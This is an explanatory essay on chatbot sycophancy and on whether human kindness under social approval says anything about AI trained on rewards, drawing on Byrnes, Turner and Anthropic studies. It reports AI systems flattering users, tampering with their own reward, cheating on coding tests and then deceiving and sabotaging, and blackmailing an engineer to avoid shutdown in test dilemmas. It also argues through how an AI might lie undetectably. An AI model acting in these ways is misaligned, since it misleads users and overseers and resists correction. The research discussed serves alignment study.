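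A falling sycophancy score can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues separate how strongly a model favors its answer from how far the user's claim moves it. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 point and the user's claim pushes the model 1.5 points toward the wrong one, so the model switches. If further training raises the lead to 3 points, the same push no longer changes the answer, and the model looks less sycophantic even though the user influences it just as much. It would still switch on harder questions, where the right answer has a smaller lead.

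### Reducing sycophancy

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic choices from Claude 2's reward model by adding a request for truthfulness to the conversations it scored. Clubic's *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* (2026) reports a study by Lorenzo de la Loza and Vijay Madisetti of the Georgia Institute of Technology, in which an instruction not to agree merely to please the user reduced the confirmation of delusions by 73.8 percent. Telling the model to check its reply for sycophancy before sending it raised the reduction to 77 percent. The study covered eight models and 1,280 conversations, but all the users were simulated, so it can't show how well the instruction would work with people who are ill.

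Training can also help. OpenAI reported large drops in flattery between GPT-4o and GPT-5 after using a sycophancy score as a reward. Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers that training doesn't increase agreement with false beliefs. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.24 points, and the model would still agree 20 percent of the time. To get below 20 percent, the developer would need a larger penalty or better examples earlier in training, where Yang and colleagues recommend starting.

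Any penalty for sycophancy requires a judge who can tell when the user is wrong. This is straightforward for arithmetic, but in a family quarrel the chatbot gets only one side of the story. A model trained to disagree more often would sometimes tell people to apologize for things they hadn't done. It could instead ask how the other relative would describe what happened, which would be useful whoever was to blame.

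Companies also have to want to adopt the remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to Cheng's study by pointing to their recent work on sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. But a company that judges its chatbot by ratings and return visits may consider an honest version worse.

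## Whether the human record weakens the contrast with AI training

Most people like to please others, but they will still sometimes tell a friend that he owes his sister an apology. Chatbots trained on approval do this less often. This may be because their design differs from people's, or because they have faced more pressure to please. That pressure varies widely between human lives, so the table compares three lives with preference training.

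| | Child growing up | Adult posting for likes | Ruler nobody can remove | Chatbot in preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the pressure | Parents, friends, teachers | Followers and a ranking algorithm | Courtiers who want favours | Developers, through a reward model |
| How much | Mild, over many years | Small rewards, very often | Constant flattery, little criticism | Heavy, though developers limit it |
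| How many signals | Many, including sympathy and curiosity | One prominent count, plus life offline | Many, but few honest opinions | A few scores, usually combined into one |
| Can the learner seek out its own reward? | Yes, by choosing friends | Yes, by choosing topics and audiences | Yes, by promoting flatterers | Only through its answers |
| Do others push back? | Often | Sometimes, mostly offline | Rarely | Testers and users do, often late |
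| What happens to character | Usually fairly kind, within limits the community sets | Angrier posts, with little known about conduct offline | Some rulers become cruel | Mostly helpful, with a tendency to flatter |

The ruler acts as a rater when he promotes the courtiers who flatter him, and also as a learner when he finds out from their applause what he can get away with.

None of these people is a close match for the chatbot. A reward model shapes its behavior much more strongly than parents shape a child's. And while a teenager whose parents disapprove of him can find friends who don't, a chatbot in ordinary preference training answers the prompts it gets, and the same reward model scores every answer.

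Future systems may have more freedom to seek out their own reward, much as the ruler can. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes responds to the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards that might depend on measurements such as profits, exam results or a user's heart rate. Byrnes points out that an agent rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records could take the tracker from its owner and attach it to a paint shaker.

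### The argument from ordinary kindness

The hopeful argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Flatterers, advertisers and like counts can exploit people's social drives.
2. Most people are fairly kind anyway.
3. Therefore, exploitable drives don't have to produce bad character.

Good evidence supports both premises, at least when kindness takes as little effort as reporting a lost wallet. But the premises mostly describe people in different roles, because flattery works on raters, while learners are the ones who acquire kindness.

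We can repair the argument by looking at parents, who are also exploitable raters. They can't always tell whether a child has brushed their teeth or only wet the toothbrush, and they sometimes punish the wrong child. Their children still mostly turn out fairly kind, so an exploitable rater doesn't always produce a learner with bad character.

This shows that an imperfect reward doesn't always produce bad character. Like Byrnes's story about the aliens, though, it shows only what is possible, not how likely it is in an AI system.

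Alex Turner thinks the possibility is valuable in itself. If some people really do care about strangers or animals that can do nothing for them, then some process made them care, and researchers can study it without guessing whether it exists. Similarly, the principles that keep a bird in the air also work for a cargo plane, even though no bird can lift a ton.

### What reward does to a learner

Turner also explains how a learner can avoid becoming obsessed with its own reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he imagines going for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that seeing friends will be fun or that the pizza shop is nearby. Most people aren't thinking about stimulating their brain's reward system, so the reward doesn't strengthen that thought. After many such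 evenings, they want friends and pizza rather than the reward itself.

He applies the same reasoning to a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens what the robot was doing at the time, which was recognizing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later discovers the button that delivers the reward, pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish therefore has a reason to avoid the button, much as people who love their families have a reason to avoid heroin.

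Turner also rejects the idea that because training selects for learners that get a lot of reward, it must produce a learner that wants reward. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet few people make that their main aim.

His account has limits. He concedes that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, so they care somewhat about how rewards feel. His essay also covers only one family of training methods. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, mentions an objection from the writer known as Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of methods.

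Language models raise another difficulty. Their pretraining text discusses reward, so they can already produce thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner has accepted this point, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model whose main goal is reward. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model step by step toward tampering with its own reward, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

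If raters prefer flattery, training strengthens a chatbot's habit of flattering, and it hardly matters whether the model wants reward. Turner himself says that reward reinforces whatever led to it, so an exploitable reward will sometimes reinforce the wrong thing. His argument gives us less reason to expect an AI to try to seize control of its own score, but a score that favours bad conduct would still reinforce that conduct.

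### The argument from modest pressure

A more pessimistic argument starts from the conditions in which we usually see kindness:

1. People have mostly shown their kindness when those around them had similar power and nobody was trying very hard to corrupt them.
2. A proxy that works under mild pressure often fails under strong pressure.
3. Therefore, human kindness may rest on a proxy that nobody has yet pushed hard enough to break.

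The overoptimization experiments support the second premise for reward models. The premise is harder to apply to people, because the approval that taught an adult to be kind was a proxy, but the kindness isn't. A very persuasive flatterer might get a woman's money without changing how she treats neighbours she has come to care about. The argument works only if her kindness still depends on approval, or on consequences that strong pressure or great power could remove.

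Byrnes thinks people overlook this possibility in AI. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he describes an agent that cooperates in the 95 percent of situations where cooperation serves its own interests. He argues that this gives us no reason to expect it to cooperate in the other 5 percent. Its good record might be evidence only that it understands its own interests.

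In Nazi-occupied Poland, a whole family could be executed for hiding a Jewish stranger, yet some people did it for years. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognized more than 28,000 rescuers from many countries. These people stayed kind under far more pressure than a psychologist could apply in an experiment, but they were a tiny minority of those living under occupation. Strong pressure evidently doesn't overcome everyone's kindness, though it can greatly reduce the number of people who act on it.

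### What power does to people

Power also tests people, because it removes consequences that might have kept them honest. In a 2015 paper, Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder, François Pralong and John Antonakis had volunteers act as leaders who decided how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders could earn more by choosing options that reduced the group's total earnings. They did this more when they had more followers or more options to choose from. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time.

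Power may not affect everyone the same way. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. This fits the idea that pride can restrain people when others can't. However, feeling powerful for a few minutes in a laboratory is very different from running a country.

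Real rulers have more power, but they are a biased sample, since people who badly want power are more likely to get it. Parents are a broader group, and most use their almost complete power over a baby kindly. We can't infer much from this about how they would treat a helpless stranger, because evolution gave people a special tenderness for babies. Farm animals are just as helpless, and people generally treat them much worse.

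### Whether kindness needs some chance of getting caught

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether good conduct depends on the chance of being found out. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist on his shoulders.

The pessimist argues that a superintelligent AI that wanted people to admire it could brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. The AI might not stay honest either. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, which he can do because it might really happen. A much more capable AI could invent lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would have no such outcome to picture. If the pessimist is right, the desire for approval produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power,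 who can catch and shame one another.

The optimist replies that people also care what imaginary judges would think of them. For example, someone might try to live up to a cartoon hero. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so this desire gives the person no reason to seek power over anyone. The pessimist points out that some people write stories in which their hero compliments them, but the optimist dismisses this as very uncommon.

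The pessimist then argues that imagined approval needs occasional support from real approval, because people's thinking and behavior deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He had a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years, and Byrnes thinks he stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee's government also detained political opponents without trial, so his critics might dispute the example. The optimist adds that even if people need this support, developers might be able to build an AI that doesn't. The pessimist doubts it, because a feeling that no longer responds to experience causes its own problems.

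Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. He is most hopeful about pride in honesty that grows out of a love of understanding. He also warns against mistaking caution for good character, since a ruthless AI that was afraid of getting caught would behave well until it had a really good plan.

The human record can't settle this question, because even the most secure dictator was once a child whom other people could punish. Whatever pride he has in being decent began to form then. An AI could become much more powerful than its raters soon after training, or even during it, so it might never be weak for a comparable period.

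### Whether people game their own rewards

The argument from modest pressure also assumes that people don't optimize very hard for their own rewards. Status seeking may be an exception. A reader of Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton asked him why people seem to game some of their rewards and not others. A mathematician, for example, would probably refuse a drug that made her feel as if she had solved a famous problem.

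Byrnes replied that curiosity and admiration are innate rewards, but solving famous problems isn't. He thinks people already game curiosity by doing crosswords and admiration by seeking status. The mathematician would refuse a false memory of success because it would involve no real discovery or admiration. She would also refuse a pill that only felt as good, as many people refuse cocaine. But Byrnes expects that at least some mathematicians would accept if someone secretly gave them the solution and let them take all the credit.

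He thinks others would turn the offer down because admiration doesn't feel good to them when they know they haven't earned it. Adam Smith saw the same difference between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it. If Byrnes is right, the difference comes from a reward that depends on what people are thinking, so some people's rewards are much easier to game than others'.

Another reader asked why people don't form groups and admire one another all day. Byrnes replied that friends do enjoy this, up to a point, but if a friend will think you are wonderful whatever you do, impressing her stops feeling important and you look for someone else to impress. Being a good audience also means setting aside what you want to talk about, as when one boy wants to talk about trains and the other about dinosaurs.

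These limits make human rewards hard to exploit heavily. A fixed reward model lacks them and gives a compliment the same score the thousandth time as the first.

People can also change whose approval they care about. A reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* described replacing the imagined person who judged them with a fictional character of their choosing. The reader had been selfless to an unhealthy degree, but afterwards they felt proud of doing things for their own benefit, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is only one person's account of their own mind. But people do something similar when they leave critical friends for an admiring crowd, so choosing one's own judge may be a common way for people to become less kind.

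Byrnes's pessimist suspects that, in the long run, human culture drifts toward gaming our own rewards, even though nobody plans it. His optimist replies that a single powerful AI could notice such a drift in its own values and prevent it, which is much harder for a culture with nobody in charge.

### The argument from different design

Another argument would apply even if human kindness could survive any amount of pressure:

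1. Human kindness depends on particular features of human brains and societies.
2. AI systems lack many of these features.
3. Therefore, human kindness gives us little reason to expect that similar training will make an AI kind.

Pessimists have several reasons for accepting the first premise. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for keeping promises could have helped them form many of the same ones, and an AI might learn to build that reputation instead of learning to be kind. People may also feel one another's pain because they understand other minds using the same mechanisms that produce their own feelings. An AI that understood people in some other way might predict our pain accurately without minding it.

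Even AIs that came to share other people's aims could differ in how fully they shared them and how long they stayed patient, and some combinations would not look like kindness to us. Reflection might then widen the gap between an AI's kindness and ours. A woman who noticed that she was kind only to people she could see might decide to care about distant strangers as well, whereas an AI that noticed this about itself might decide that its kindness was a mistake and get rid of it.

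Byrnes agrees with much of this for agents that learn mainly from reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that they will have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately include it, which nobody yet knows how to do. He also thinks human institutions depend on Approval Reward. If 99 percent of judges and tax inspectors take pride in following the rules, they have a reasonable chance of keeping the other 1 percent under control. Powerful AIs that followed rules only when doing so benefited them would provide no such majority. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions don't constrain AI systems as they constrain people.

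Chatbots are a partial exception because they first learn by predicting human text. If the next letter in a passage is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" there. Byrnes contrasts this with people, who imitate others because they want to. A boy may take up skateboarding because someone he admires does it, but is less likely to if someone he despises does. Since chatbots copy people directly, Byrnes accepts their apparent niceness as some evidence that they aren't secretly indifferent to us. He thinks they behave worse as reinforcement learning contributes more to their abilities.

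Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough to keep AI under human control. He said that training on human data gives us something that "understands human values fairly innately now". But an AI could understand human values without caring about them, just as many people with psychopathy know what others want but don't care.

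Garriga-Alonso's other reason for optimism doesn't depend on comparing AI with people. He expects progress to be gradual enough for developers to fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Unlike parents, who can't raise the same child twice, developers can try again, as long as they notice their failures and can recover from them.

Designing AI differently from humans can also remove human faults. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight. Developers also wouldn't have to copy the human route to good character. Byrnes's preferred route to honesty starts with a dislike of confusion and passes through admiration and pride. He admits it is so convoluted that he would never have proposed it without the human example. His pessimist finds this terrifying, while his optimist thinks it suggests there may be better routes nobody has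 thought of.

The argument from different design is therefore a reason not to rely on the human record, but it doesn't show that training an AI to be good will fail. We need evidence from trained models to show that.

### How far trained character carries over

Bad behaviour learned on one kind of task can spread to others. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks, by passing the tests without properly doing the work, also began to deceive people and attempt sabotage, though nobody had trained them to. When the researchers told a model during training that this cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly didn't develop the other bad behaviour.

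One explanation is that cheating without permission taught the models that they were the kind of AI that does bad things. A boy who picks locks with his parents' permission is less likely to think of himself as a burglar than one who does it in secret. If this explanation is right, the effect of a reward on character depends partly on what the rewarded act means to the learner.

Good habits can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas, including one where an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to stop him from shutting it down. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three such tests after different kinds of extra training.

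| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | About zero |

The advice differed greatly from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

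Another drawback of training on similar dilemmas was that it raised the test scores, which were a proxy for good character, without reducing misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some training of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The documents a model is trained on before this stage also matter. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing different sets of principles, then on identical examples of good behaviour, and found that the models could end up with different values. This supports the pessimists' view that the same lessons can affect learners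 differently, but it also gives developers a way to influence the result.

Human kindness can be as narrow as the good behaviour of a model trained only on dilemmas like those in the tests. The planter's son in Virginia was good to his sick aunt and indifferent to the people his family had enslaved. Developers can at least look for such limits in a model by testing copies of it in thousands of situations before release. The tests are less informative if the model recognizes them, so Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated Anthropic's published account of the blackmail scenario.
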